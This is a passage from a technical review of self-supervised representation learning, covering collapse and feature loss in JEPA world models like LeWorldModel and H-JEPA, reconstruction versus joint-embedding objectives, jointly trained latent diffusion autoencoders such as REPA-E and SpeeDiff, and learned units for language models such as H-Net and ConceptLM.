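With its default settings, LeWorldModel kept only the score. An untrained encoder contained usable information about the ball and bats, so training had removed it. (A caption in the paper lists the bats among the features LeWorldModel kept, but the measurements contradict it.) Six numbers describe the positions and score in this game and the representation has 192, so lack of room was not the cause. The ball's movement is deterministic, but harder to predict than a score that rarely changes.

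The modified version applies SIGReg to all time steps together instead of each one separately. With tuned settings it recovered everything in Pong, so the failure there was avoidable. In the golf game, the same approach left much of the information unreadable. The tuning also used the environment's known features or results, which a designer may not have for a new environment.

MotionJEPA adds a task that requires information about movement. It subtracts each image from the next, and a separate encoder turns the difference into a vector $d_t$. A small network then has to predict $d_t$ from the representations of the two original images, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. Since the difference image shows what moved, the representations must contain that information. SIGReg also applies to $d_t$, which could otherwise collapse to a constant. The method worked with the same settings in all three of the researchers'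 games. It would probably work less well with a moving camera, because the whole background would appear in the difference image.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, found that the effects of actions can also fade from a world model. They started from one state in Two-Room, tried various actions, and checked whether actions with more different physical results also led to more different predictions. The rank correlation for LeWorldModel was only 0.35, out of a perfect 1. According to Qiao and colleagues, its Gaussian penalty could not detect this because it is computed from the representations in a batch without reference to the actions, so varied images are enough to satisfy it. But planning depends on the relationship between an action and the change that follows it.

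### Recovering the action from two states

An inverse-dynamics term makes the representation record that relationship. A small network $I$ receives the representations of two consecutive states and has to work out which action came between them:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\big\|I(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\big\|^2.$$

If the representation records only the background, $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ are the same whatever the agent did, and $I$ can predict the action only from the scene. To lower the loss further, the encoder has to represent something the action changed. The two-room model of Terver and colleagues succeeded only with this extra action-prediction task.

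Zhang and colleagues needed the inverse-dynamics term for DROID, a collection of videos of real robot arms in which the room, lighting and objects change with every episode. They scored each plan by how closely it followed the path of a human operator, with 0 for an arm that does not move. LeWorldModel scored 0 without the term and became a strong baseline with it. The term was not needed on the simulated cube task, probably because the scene hardly changes. Differences between episodes made up 28 per cent of the variance of the representations on the cube task, compared with 75 per cent on DROID.

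Qiao and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics term to LeWorldModel. A network could predict the action from the state alone in some cases, such as near a door, which an agent usually moves towards. Qiao and colleagues therefore subtract the network's response to no change from its response to the observed change, leaving only what the change contributes. In Two-Room, raising the term's weight from 0.05 to 5 increased the success rate from 85.2 to 92.8 per cent, and then doubling the weight brought no further gain.

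They also added noise to the images and used the model to predict which of several actions would have the largest effect. In Two-Room, the action it picked fell short of the best one by 16 per cent on average without the inverse dynamics term and by 9 per cent with it. On Push-T, the term reduced the shortfall from 39 to 31 per cent. The paper's most striking result is a rise in success from 15.3 to 81.5 per cent on Push-T with noisy images, but this cannot be credited to inverse dynamics alone because the full method also trains on noisy images.

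The table for Pong shows the limit of this remedy. A model that relied only on recovering actions kept the bats, which the agent controls, but lost the ball and the score. Similarly, a model could infer a driver's steering from how the view of the road shifts, without representing a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The term also needs recordings of the actions, and it may miss an action whose effect appears only later. Combining it with SIGReg, as Zhang and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues do, encourages the encoder to keep other features, but does not guarantee that the pedestrian will be among them.

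### Rotated factors

A representation can keep all the information and still mix the underlying factors. Rotating the factors of a round Gaussian cloud leaves its distribution unchanged, which is why Locatello and colleagues could prove that unlabelled images do not identify them. Liu and colleagues showed that LeWorldModel's loss has the same ambiguity. If $R$ is any rotation,

$$\|R\hat z-Rz\|^2=\|\hat z-z\|^2,$$

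so the prediction error does not change, and neither does the Gaussian. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a representation with one number per factor from one in which every number mixes all the factors. Their argument covers rotations, not every possible kind of mixing.

PLDM's representation is a practical example of mixing. In the cube task, a nonlinear decoder could recover almost all of the true state from it ($R^2$ of 0.989). But when Liu and colleagues paired each number in the representation with the factor it matched best, the average correlation was only 0.485.

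Mixing the factors by rotation doesn't harm LeWorldModel's planner, because it uses only distances, which rotation preserves. For uses that do need separate factors, Liu and colleagues proved that a sufficient variety of actions can identify them. With $d$ factors, their theorem requires $2d+1$ actions that affect the factors in sufficiently different ways, and images that reveal the whole state. In simulations, the average match between the representation's numbers and the factors rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty.

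Liu and colleagues' model, A-JEPA, also transferred better than LeWorldModel to unfamiliar robots. They trained it on three types of robot arm and tested it on two others. After 20 predicted steps, its $R^2$ was still about 0.9 on both, whereas LeWorldModel's was 0.01 on one and 0.52 on the other. Separated factors may not be the cause, since A-JEPA also has a different predictor and loss, and Liu and colleagues claim only an association. The scores also don't compare how well the models predict the same physical quantities, because each model predicted its own representations.

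### H-JEPA and the case against stacking

H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, implements LeCun's proposal for a stack of JEPAs. The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Each higher level has an encoder that re-encodes the representation from the level below, and a predictor whose steps cover twice as much time. All the levels train together, each with a prediction loss and a SIGReg penalty.

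Planning starts at the top. The highest level looks for a sequence of large steps towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. The lowest level chooses the actual movements. Zhang and colleagues tested stacks of different heights on goals that were mostly further away than those in the original LeWorldModel tests. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

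| Task | One level (LeWorldModel) | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze) | 18.0 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Crossing four rooms, with a moving distractor | 40.7 | 81.3 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 32.0 | 47.3 | 60.0 | 55.3 |
| Push-T | 40.0 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 0.7 |

The three-level model performed best on every task except Push-T. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to Push-T's short recordings. Higher levels need long clips, so the three-level model could use only 58 per cent of the training data and the four-level model only 14 per cent.

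These gains seem to contradict Korchinski and colleagues' argument that stacking is largely redundant because a single network that predicts its own representations already learns increasingly abstract ones. But a stack also divides a long plan into short ones, which could help even if the higher levels learned no new representation. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing H-JEPA with HWM, a planner with several time scales but only one latent space. HWM also beat LeWorldModel on all four tasks. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as HWM in the maze, somewhat more often with the cube, and about equally often in the four rooms and on Push-T. Much of the benefit of stacking therefore comes from planning at several time scales.

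When separate latent spaces help, they appear to do so by leaving out information. In the maze, probes could read the robot's position accurately at every level, including the lowest, while the pose of its legs became harder to read at higher levels. The abstract feature was already present in the single-level representation, as the redundancy argument would suggest. However, a planner that measures distance to the goal at the lowest level also counts differences in leg pose, which are irrelevant to reaching a place. In the four-room task, Zhang and colleagues kept the lowest level's predictor and changed only the space in which they measured that distance. The three-level model's success rate rose from 43.3 per cent with the lowest space to 71.3 per cent with the highest.

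This filtering depends on the data. It occurred where some features, such as legs, changed at least three times as fast as others, such as position. In Push-T and the cube task, where the ratio was below two, the higher levels kept nearly everything. Measuring distance in the highest space of the three-level cube model lowered its success rate from 24.7 to 14.0 per cent.

Separate levels can also learn from different data. In another maze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the lower level on random exploration, froze it, and then trained the upper level on more purposeful movement. This two-level model succeeded in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for the best model whose levels trained together on the same data.

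H-JEPA therefore refutes the broad claim that stacking is useless, but not the narrower claim that a single network can learn the abstract features by itself. Testing the narrower claim on video would require comparing how much data a stack and a single network each need before a probe can read the same abstract feature from them.

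## Tying the representation to raw data

A penalty on the distribution does not determine what a representation records. Predicting raw data ties the representation to the content of the photograph, because no change to the weights can alter the target. In the one-number model, the target becomes the hidden brightness $y$ instead of $wy$, and $p$ becomes a decoder that turns the representation back into a brightness:

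$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx-y)^2\big]=(pw-r)^2+1-r^2.$$

A collapsed encoder, with $w=0$, now gives a loss of 1, while the lowest possible loss is $1-r^2$, or 0.36 for $r=0.8$. The encoder can still shrink if the decoder grows to compensate, but the brightness can still be recovered for any nonzero $w$. Keeping a feature also lowers the loss when the feature is only weakly predictive. For the dog's open mouth, with $r=0.3$, using the feature lowers the loss from 1 to 0.91, whereas the joint loss on representations fell when the encoder dropped it.

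### Masked autoencoders

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, turned pixel prediction into a practical method, the masked autoencoder (MAE). For a photograph cut into 196 patches, it works as follows:

1. A program hides a random 75 per cent of the patches, which leaves 49.
2. The encoder processes only those 49 and turns each into a vector.
3. A much smaller decoder receives these vectors, with a placeholder at every hidden position, and predicts the missing pixels.
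4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the error. Researchers later discard the decoder.

Skipping most of the patches in the encoder helps make training at least three times as fast. Hiding so many patches also makes the task harder to solve with local detail. If one patch of the dog's face is missing, the model can extend the surrounding fur. If most of the head is missing, it does better by inferring from an ear and a paw that there is a dog and which way it is facing. The hope is that abstract features will form because they help predict detail.

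Models that learn from pixels do learn abstract features to some extent. After fine-tuning, the largest network reached 87.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time among methods that used only ImageNet's main dataset. SALT's teacher also learned from pixels, and its students still surpassed V-JEPA 2. But as with BEiT, a high score after fine-tuning does not show that the abstract features were easy to read before fine-tuning.

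### Strong and weak irrelevant features

Pixel targets reward a feature for the variation it explains, whether or not the feature is useful. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when this matters in linear models. Their data have independent features, some important and some irrelevant. They make altered copies of each example by adding random noise to its features.

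The reconstruction model has to recover the original from an altered copy. The joint-embedding model has to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same original, under a constraint against collapse like VICReg's. Both models can represent only as many features as there are important ones.

Let $s$ be a feature's natural variance and $a$ the variance that the alterations add. With unlimited data, the formulas for the best solutions reduce to a score for each feature, and each model keeps the features with the highest scores:

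$$\text{reconstruction: }\ \frac{s^2}{s+a}\qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: }\ \frac{s}{s+a}$$

The reconstruction score is how much keeping the feature lowers the error. The joint-embedding score is the correlation between the feature's values in two altered copies. The reconstruction score is $s$ times the joint-embedding score, so only reconstruction favours a feature for varying a lot.

Suppose there is room for one feature. Whether the dog's mouth is open is important, with $s=1$ and $a=0.25$, so it scores 0.8 under both objectives. The brightness of the lawn is irrelevant. If the program never alters the brightness, two copies always agree on it, and even joint embedding keeps it instead of the mouth. The table shows how much variance the alterations must add to the brightness before each model prefers the mouth:

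| Natural variance of the brightness | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 92.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.025 |

With one important feature, reconstruction needs less help from the alterations if the irrelevant feature has lower variance than the important one, and joint embedding needs less if it has higher variance. With several important features, let $R$ and $J$ be the lowest reconstruction and joint-embedding scores among them. Reconstruction then needs less help if every irrelevant feature's variance is below $R/J$, and joint embedding needs less if every one is above it.

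Without labels, more data does not remove either requirement, because only the alterations indicate that the lawn doesn't matter. In supervised learning, more data does remove them, because the model receives many examples with the same label and different lawns.

Van Assel and colleagues also compared deep networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, which they corrupted to different degrees. As pixelation went from mild to severe, MAE's linear-probe score fell from 64.9 to 46.8 per cent and DINO's from 68.7 to 60.2. Averaged over pixelation, random noise and zoom blur, MAE lost about 25 per cent of its accuracy, BYOL 12 per cent and DINO 10.5. These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the cause it proposes, since the methods also alter their training images differently and BYOL uses a different type of network.

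### Noisy features in linear networks

The alterations only partly explain the difference. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied how training proceeds in deep linear networks, in a setting where both objectives learn similar representations. They found that a JEPA is biased towards features with high regression coefficients. A feature's regression coefficient is the change in the target that goes with a one-unit change in the feature. It is $b=c/\sigma^2$, where $c$ is the covariance of the feature with its target and $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance. Noise in a feature raises $\sigma^2$ without raising $c$, so a noisy feature has a low coefficient.

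The one-number model shows a simple version of this bias. Both weights start at the same tiny positive value and train at the same rate. Under reconstruction, training stops when $pw=b$, with $w=\sqrt b$, so the feature's variance in the representation is $w^2\sigma^2=c$. Under latent prediction with a stop-gradient, training stops at $p=b$ and $w=b$, so the variance is $bc$.

Suppose a clean feature has $\sigma^2=1$ and a noisy one has $\sigma^2=4$, both with $c=0.8$. Reconstruction gives both a variance of 0.8, while latent prediction gives the clean feature 0.64 and the noisy one 0.16. Predicting representations can therefore suppress noise even without alterations chosen to remove it. But a feature with a high coefficient isn't necessarily relevant, since the walls in the two-room experiment were also perfectly predictable.

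Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features vary little and nobody knows which alterations are safe. Clean measurements from a laboratory instrument may fit, but photographs with busy backgrounds usually don't. Reconstruction also suits tasks where the details themselves matter, such as image generation, where the model has to draw the grass as well as the dog.

### Compressing first and generating second

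In a latent diffusion model, an autoencoder's encoder turns images into codes, called latents, its decoder turns latents back into images, and a diffusion network learns to generate the latents. *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) encodes a 256-by-256 photograph as a 16-by-16 grid with 32 numbers, or channels, at each position. The code therefore has 8,192 numbers, while the photograph has 196,608 pixel values. This is a large reduction when the diffusion network has to run 250 times to produce one image.

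Developers usually freeze the autoencoder before training the diffusion network. This keeps the diffusion loss from shrinking the code, and it lets them compute each photograph's code once and store it. The disadvantage is that they have to fix the code before they can test whether it is easy for a generator to model.

A code that reconstructs photographs well can be hard to generate. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of channels in their largest model from 32 to 128, the pixel accuracy of its reconstructions improved from 25.5 to 27.4 decibels. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of its generated images, where lower is better, rose from 1.69 to 3.26. FID compares the statistics of generated and real photographs in the features of a network trained on ImageNet labels.

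The way the codes cluster matters too. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Effective Tokenizers for Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fitted mixtures of bell-shaped clusters to the codes of several autoencoders. Diffusion networks trained on codes that needed fewer clusters generally had a lower loss and produced better images. In their theoretical analysis, the number of training samples that may be needed grows with the fourth power of the number of clusters, so twice as many clusters may require 16 times as many samples.

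Chen and colleagues trained their autoencoder, MAETok, to reconstruct photographs with 40 to 60 per cent of the patches hidden. Masking improved generation but slightly worsened reconstruction. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further, which restored the detail without changing the code. Masking helped even when the model predicted only pixels, but the full version also predicts features from DINOv2 and another pretrained encoder.

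Even a low diffusion loss can be misleading. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, built a two-dimensional example in which an autoencoder with better reconstruction and a lower diffusion loss produced worse samples. The type of autoencoder they studied adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each code. For small noise, the reconstruction error is about

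$$\|x-D(\mu)\|^2+\sigma^2\,T(\mu),$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $\mu$ the code without noise, and $T(\mu)$ a measure of how strongly the decoder's output changes when the code does. Training therefore shrinks $\sigma$, and the codes end up in a region so thin that a small error during generation lands outside it, where the decoder has never learned to draw anything sensible. Li and colleagues add a penalty of about $\lambda/\sigma^2$. The noise then settles at $\sigma^4=\lambda/T(\mu)$, so it stays larger where the decoder is less sensitive.

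### REPA-E

These remedies still require a designer to guess what the generator will find easy. REPA-E, which Xingjian Leng and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the autoencoder and the diffusion network together, but does not let the diffusion loss change the code. Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, describe the procedure:

1. The encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code. The program rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives $z$.
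2. The program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$, where $t$ is now the share of noise.
3. The diffusion network predicts $\epsilon-z$. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from training the encoder.
4. A small network converts the diffusion network's intermediate features into vectors $h_n$, one for each of $N$ patches. An alignment loss compares them with the features $T_n(x)$ that a frozen DINO-type encoder computes from the clean photograph:

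$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(1-\cos(h_n(z_t),\,T_n(x))\big).$$

5. The alignment loss trains the diffusion network and, through $z_t$, the encoder. The usual reconstruction loss continues to train the encoder and decoder.

A constant code would not match the frozen encoder's features, because they differ from photograph to photograph. Zhang and colleagues list an FID for REPA-E of 3.46 after 80 passes through ImageNet and 1.83 after 800. For REPA, an earlier method that uses the alignment loss with a frozen autoencoder, they list 7.90 and 5.90 at the same two points.

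It is tempting to credit joint training for the improvement. Yue and colleagues tested this by removing the diffusion loss and keeping the prediction of pretrained features from noisy codes. They then froze each autoencoder, trained a new text-to-image generator on its codes, and scored the generator on GenEval, which checks whether images match their descriptions:

| Autoencoder | After 4,000 steps | After 32,000 steps |
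|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 11.7 | 47.6 |
| REPA-E | 26.3 | 60.6 |
| Feature prediction without a diffusion loss | 24.6 | 60.9 |

Almost all of REPA-E's benefit to the code therefore came from predicting a supplied representation. REPA-E also trains a generator alongside the code, but the test doesn't measure any benefit to that generator, because every generator in the table was trained from scratch.

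Predicting from a noisy code may help because of where it puts the information. If the codes have variance $\nu_i$ along direction $i$, the ratio of signal to noise in $z_t$ is

$$\frac{(1-t)^2\,\nu_i}{t^2}.$$

Information survives noise best in high-variance directions, so training pushes the encoder to put whatever predicts the target there. Earlier work found that diffusion networks learn those directions first. Yue and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. Their final method also reconstructs the photograph from the noisy code, to keep fine detail that pretrained features may omit.

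### SpeeDiff's feedback from pixels

SpeeDiff uses the diffusion loss to train the encoder directly. When Zhang and colleagues simply added that loss to the autoencoder's, the FID after 80 passes was 33.95, worse than the 13.02 from training in sequence. The network predicted the clean code almost perfectly, but images decoded from its predictions were far from the originals.

Ordinary reconstruction did not prevent this because it uses codes without noise. In a one-number version, let the code be $wx$, where $x$ has variance 1, and mix it with an equal share of noise. The decoder can recover $x$ exactly from a clean code for any $w$ other than zero, by dividing by $w$. For the best linear prediction from the noisy code, the errors are

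$$\text{in the code: }\frac{w^2}{1+w^2}\qquad\qquad\text{in the brightness: }\frac{1}{1+w^2}.$$

Shrinking $w$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the error in the code from 0.5 to 0.01 but raises the error in the brightness from 0.5 to 0.99. A loss on the brightness therefore penalizes the shrinking.

SpeeDiff adds such a loss for whole photographs. If $V$ is the diffusion network's prediction of $\epsilon-z$, the implied clean code is $\hat z=z_t-tV$. The decoder $D$ turns this estimate into pixels, and training lowers

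$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|D(\hat z)-x\|^2,$$

together with a second measure of visual difference. There is no stop-gradient, so the loss trains the encoder, decoder and diffusion network. Its weight needs little tuning. In a smaller model, weights from 0.5 to 4 gave FIDs between 6.1 and 6.9, compared with 12.7 without the loss.

To isolate the effect of the diffusion loss on the code, Zhang and colleagues ran each version with that loss blocked from the encoder and with it allowed through. The table gives the FID after 80 passes, and each row adds one change to the row above:

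| Version | Diffusion loss blocked | Diffusion loss trains the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder and diffusion network from scratch | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| With feedback from pixels | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| With newer network designs | 7.52 | 3.66 |
| With alignment to DINOv3 features | 3.47 | 1.69 |

Once the pixel loss was in place, letting the diffusion loss shape the code roughly halved the FID in every version. This doesn't contradict the test of REPA-E, which had always blocked that loss. The code also works without the network that helped form it, since a new diffusion network trained on the frozen code reached an FID of 1.73, almost the same as the original's 1.69. As with SeLa's labels, the code had to develop during joint training but could then serve as a fixed target.

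The speedup is large but smaller than the paper's headline figure, which is training more than 140 times as fast as SiT, a standard diffusion model. That figure counts training steps rather than time and uses the version with DINOv3. Without DINOv3, SpeeDiff needed 0.17 million steps to match the FID that training in sequence reached after 4 million. Each step took about twice as long, so training was 12 times as fast in time, and it used about twice the memory. The factor of 12 excludes the time needed to train the other method's autoencoder first, but some of it may come from the newer network designs.

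Attempts at joint training other than Wang and Zhang's counter the shrinking in different ways. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) applies the diffusion loss to a text encoder gradually, after reconstruction has given the encoder a usable code. *SimFlow* (2025) replaces the diffusion network with a normalizing flow, a generator made of invertible steps, and reports that joint training produced a smoother code that was easier to model.

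### The return of the pretrained encoder

The best results still depend on a representation from a pretrained encoder. SpeeDiff's final FID was 1.50 with DINOv3 and 2.42 without it. REPA-E needs such an encoder because the alignment loss is the only new training signal for its code. *UniRA* (2026) uses a self-supervised model more directly, as the starting point for its image encoder, which it then trains to reconstruct pixels. Like DINO-WM, these generators rely on an encoder whose training had to prevent collapse.

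SpeeDiff without DINOv3 comes closer to learning its code from scratch. Its FID after 200 passes is 2.42, well below REPA's 5.90 after 800, even though REPA uses pretrained features. But this version of SpeeDiff still uses a pretrained network, because its second measure of visual difference, LPIPS, compares images in the features of VGG, which was trained on ImageNet labels. Zhang and colleagues did not report how SpeeDiff performs with squared pixel error alone.

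In the experiments, letting the diffusion loss train the encoder raised the linear-probe accuracy of the codes by 9.45 per cent, so the codes became more informative about object categories as well as easier to generate. The main comparisons measured the quality of generated images, so they do not establish how such codes would compare with the representations of DINO or I-JEPA on recognition tasks.

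## Learning the units a language model predicts

Most language models avoid collapse because a program fixes their targets before training starts. This program, the tokenizer, cuts text into short pieces called tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, relies on counting alone. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary is large enough. In the text "low lower lowest", it would build "low" in two merges, and a third could produce "lowe", which has no meaning but occurs twice.

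The model then learns to predict each token $x_{t+1}$ from the tokens before it, by lowering

$$L_{\text{token}}=-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

A constant representation would give a high loss, because the model could then predict only how common each token is in general.

Tokens are still a low-level target. In the artificial grammar of Korchinski and colleagues, each additional level of abstraction multiplies the number of samples a token predictor needs. A model might therefore learn faster by predicting phrases, sentences or concepts, but counting how often sequences occur cannot identify these units. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6\times10^{18}$ sequences of four, and most of them never occur. "The dog is asleep" and "the dog's sleeping" should also count as nearly the same unit, but recognising this requires the representation of meaning that training was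 supposed to produce.

### Sentences encoded by another model

Large Concept Models, which Loïc Barrault and colleagues presented in December 2024, predict the vector of the next sentence from the vectors of the sentences so far. A ready-made sentence encoder produces these vectors. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) points out that a separate encoder defines the space in which such a model predicts. The target therefore cannot collapse, but it also cannot adapt to the prediction task.

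CoCoMix, from February 2025, instead extracts concepts from an existing language model's internal vectors and trains a new model to predict them alongside the next token.

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compares two options for what a sentence vector, or embedding, should contain. In both, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is trained to compress a passage into one vector and then write a sentence from it. For reconstructive embeddings, the passage is a single reasoning step, and the model has to write the same step again. For predictive embeddings, the passage is the question and all the steps so far, and the model has to write the next step.

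They then froze this encoder and decoder and trained another network to predict the next vector, $\hat h_{t+1}$, from the question and the earlier vectors. Squared error would have been a poor loss, because it favours an average of all the sentences that could come next, and that average may decode to none of them. The main loss therefore measures how well the frozen decoder can write the correct next sentence, $s_{t+1}$, from the predicted vector:

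$$L=-\sum_t\log p\big(s_{t+1}\mid \mathrm{Dec}(\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

A second, contrastive term pulls the predicted vector towards the one from the encoder. After training, the network can feed each predicted vector straight back into itself and write out only the answer. The table gives its accuracy in per cent in this mode, along with two ordinary versions of GPT-2:

| Method | Logic | Common sense | Maths | Planning |
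|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Steps written in words | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Reconstructive embeddings | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Predictive embeddings | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |

The decoder could reproduce at least 98.5 per cent of sentences exactly from their reconstructive embeddings. Yet on the planning task, a model that reasoned with these embeddings did worse than one that answered without intermediate steps. As with image codes, a vector can contain everything in a sentence and still be hard for a model to predict.

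Predictive embeddings did better than written steps on logic and common sense but worse on maths and planning. A variant that also pulled each predictive embedding towards the reconstructive one recovered most of the loss on planning, scoring 80.8 per cent, but its score on logic fell to 81.6 per cent. It needed 30 to 62 per cent less computation than writing the steps out. These savings assume an idealised classifier that detects when the model has reached its answer, and all the models had fewer than a billion weights.

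### H-Net and where to cut

A model can also learn its units during training. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, removed the tokenizer altogether. Their model, H-Net, reads raw bytes and learns where to cut them into chunks:

1. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector $\hat x_t$ that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. A router compares each vector with the one before it and calculates a boundary score:

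$$p_t=\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(W_q\hat x_t,\ W_k\hat x_{t-1})\big).$$

3. If $p_t$ is at least 0.5, a new chunk starts at that byte. The model keeps the vectors at these boundaries and drops the rest.
4. The main network, which contains most of the weights, processes the shortened sequence.
5. The model copies each chunk's output to all the bytes up to the next boundary and adds back fine detail from the encoder. A small decoder then predicts the next byte.

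The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ are trained, so the router can learn which changes mark a boundary. But gradient descent cannot train a yes-or-no decision directly. Raising $p_t$ from 0.70 to 0.71 does not move the boundary, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero.

H-Net gets round this by blending each chunk's output $\hat z_t$ with the blend before it, where $t$ now counts chunks and $P_t$ is the score of the chunk's boundary:

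$$\bar z_t=P_t\,\hat z_t+(1-P_t)\,\bar z_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the outputs are single numbers, the previous blend is 0.2, the new chunk's output is 1.0, and $P_t$ is 0.6. The new blend is then 0.68. If the decoder predicts the next byte best from 1.0, raising $P_t$ lowers the loss, so training makes the boundary more definite. If it predicts best from 0.2, training lowers $P_t$, and the boundary disappears once $P_t$ falls below 0.5.

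This blend gives no gradient for bytes where the router placed no boundary. H-Net therefore also multiplies each byte's copied vector by $c_t+\mathrm{sg}(1-c_t)$, where sg is a stop-gradient and the confidence $c_t$ is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1-p_t$ elsewhere. This straight-through estimator always equals 1, so the vector does not change, but its gradient is that of $c_t$, so gradient descent can adjust the score.

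The byte targets rule out a constant representation, but the chunking itself can become trivial. The model could keep every byte, which saves no computation, or keep so few that it loses information. A further loss pushes it towards one boundary in every $N$ bytes:

$$L_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG+(1-F)(1-G)\Big).$$

Here $F$ is the fraction of bytes kept and $G$ is the average score. When $F = G$, the loss reaches its minimum of 1 at $F = 1/N$. For $N=6$, it rises to 6 if the model keeps every byte and to 1.2 if it keeps none. People set the average group size and the model determines which members go in each group, as with the equal groups in SeLa.

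Hwang, Wang and Gu trained all their models on the same text and gave each the same computation per byte. At more than a billion weights, an H-Net with one level of chunks matched a Transformer (the usual type of language model) with a tokenizer. The H-Net's chunks averaged 4.7 bytes, close to the tokenizer's 4.6, although $N$ was 6.

The main network of an H-Net can itself be an H-Net, so a second level can group chunks into larger chunks. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* reports a nominal compression of about 9 times for such a model, but the chunks in the original experiments averaged about 7 bytes. The two-level H-Net overtook the Transformer after 30 billion bytes, roughly 7 per cent of the training text, and matched a Transformer twice its size on other tasks.

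The larger two-level H-Net used as much computation as its Transformer baseline but had more weights, 1.6 billion compared with 1.3 billion. In English, much of the benefit is available without learning where to cut. A version that cut at spaces matched the smaller Transformer, and learned boundaries did somewhat better. Learning where to cut should matter more when no spaces mark the units, as in Chinese and DNA. On a Chinese test of working out what pronouns refer to, H-Net raised accuracy from 59.9 to 66.3 per cent. On DNA, models that process every letter without chunking needed 3.6 times as much data as H-Net.

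### Next concept prediction

H-Net computes with larger units but still predicts bytes. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, made larger units a prediction target as well. Their model, ConceptLM, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each token into a vector, and the model averages every four vectors to form a concept $c_m$.
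2. It splits the concept into segments, each with its own codebook, a small list of learned vectors. A codebook loss moves the nearest entry towards each segment.
3. A concept module receives the earlier concepts and gives a weight $w_n$ to each entry $e_n$ of every codebook. Its prediction for a segment is the weighted sum $\hat c=\sum_n w_n e_n$.
4. The concept loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual concepts.
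5. The model adds the predicted concept to the vectors of the tokens it is about to process, and a decoder predicts the next token. A shift in position keeps the concept from revealing tokens that the decoder has yet to predict.

The model predicts with a weighted average of the codebook entries, because choosing a single entry would again block the gradient. Only the codebook loss uses the nearest entry. Suppose one codebook has the entries −1, 0 and 2, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The prediction is 0.8, and if the actual value is 1.4, the squared error is 0.36. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the second entry to the third changes the prediction to 1.0 and lowers the error to 0.16, so gradient descent can improve the prediction in small steps.

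The model has to match the continuous average $c_m$, so the targets are less discrete than the paper's title suggests. If several concepts could come next, the model's best prediction is a blend of them, as with sentence vectors. This does less harm here because the blend only guides the decoder, which still chooses each token.

The concept loss as printed has no stop-gradient on $c_m$, so the encoder could lower the loss by shrinking its vectors, like the encoder in the one-number model. The token loss has to counteract this. The larger model in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* adds the stop-gradient, so the concept loss trains its encoder only to make earlier concepts more useful for predicting later ones.

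Liu, Song and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion weights with versions that had two extra ordinary layers, to match ConceptLM's size. At the largest size, ConceptLM averaged 45.1 per cent over nine tests, while the enlarged GPT-2 averaged 43.5. But ContextLM, an earlier model that also processes groups of tokens but doesn't predict concepts from a codebook, scored 45.0, so most of the gain seems to come from processing text in groups.

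An experiment with a smaller model supports this. With the architecture unchanged, the average score was 39.6 per cent with the token loss alone, 39.5 after adding the concept loss, and 40.3 after adding the codebook loss as well. The concept loss therefore did not help without the codebook loss. When the researchers added concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model with 8 billion weights, and trained it further, it scored 47.6, compared with 47.5 for the original model after the same extra training.

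These concepts may also be too simple to help much. The GPT-2 version forms them before the first layer, so each one is little more than the average of four token embeddings. The Llama version forms them after the first layer. An average of four vectors isn't abstract if each vector describes only a single token.

### Concepts at 8.9 billion weights

NCP-ArchPreview, released in September 2026, has 8.9 billion weights and forms its concepts after 16 layers. The Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained it on 5.73 trillion tokens. After 51.3 per cent of the tokens, it reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data.

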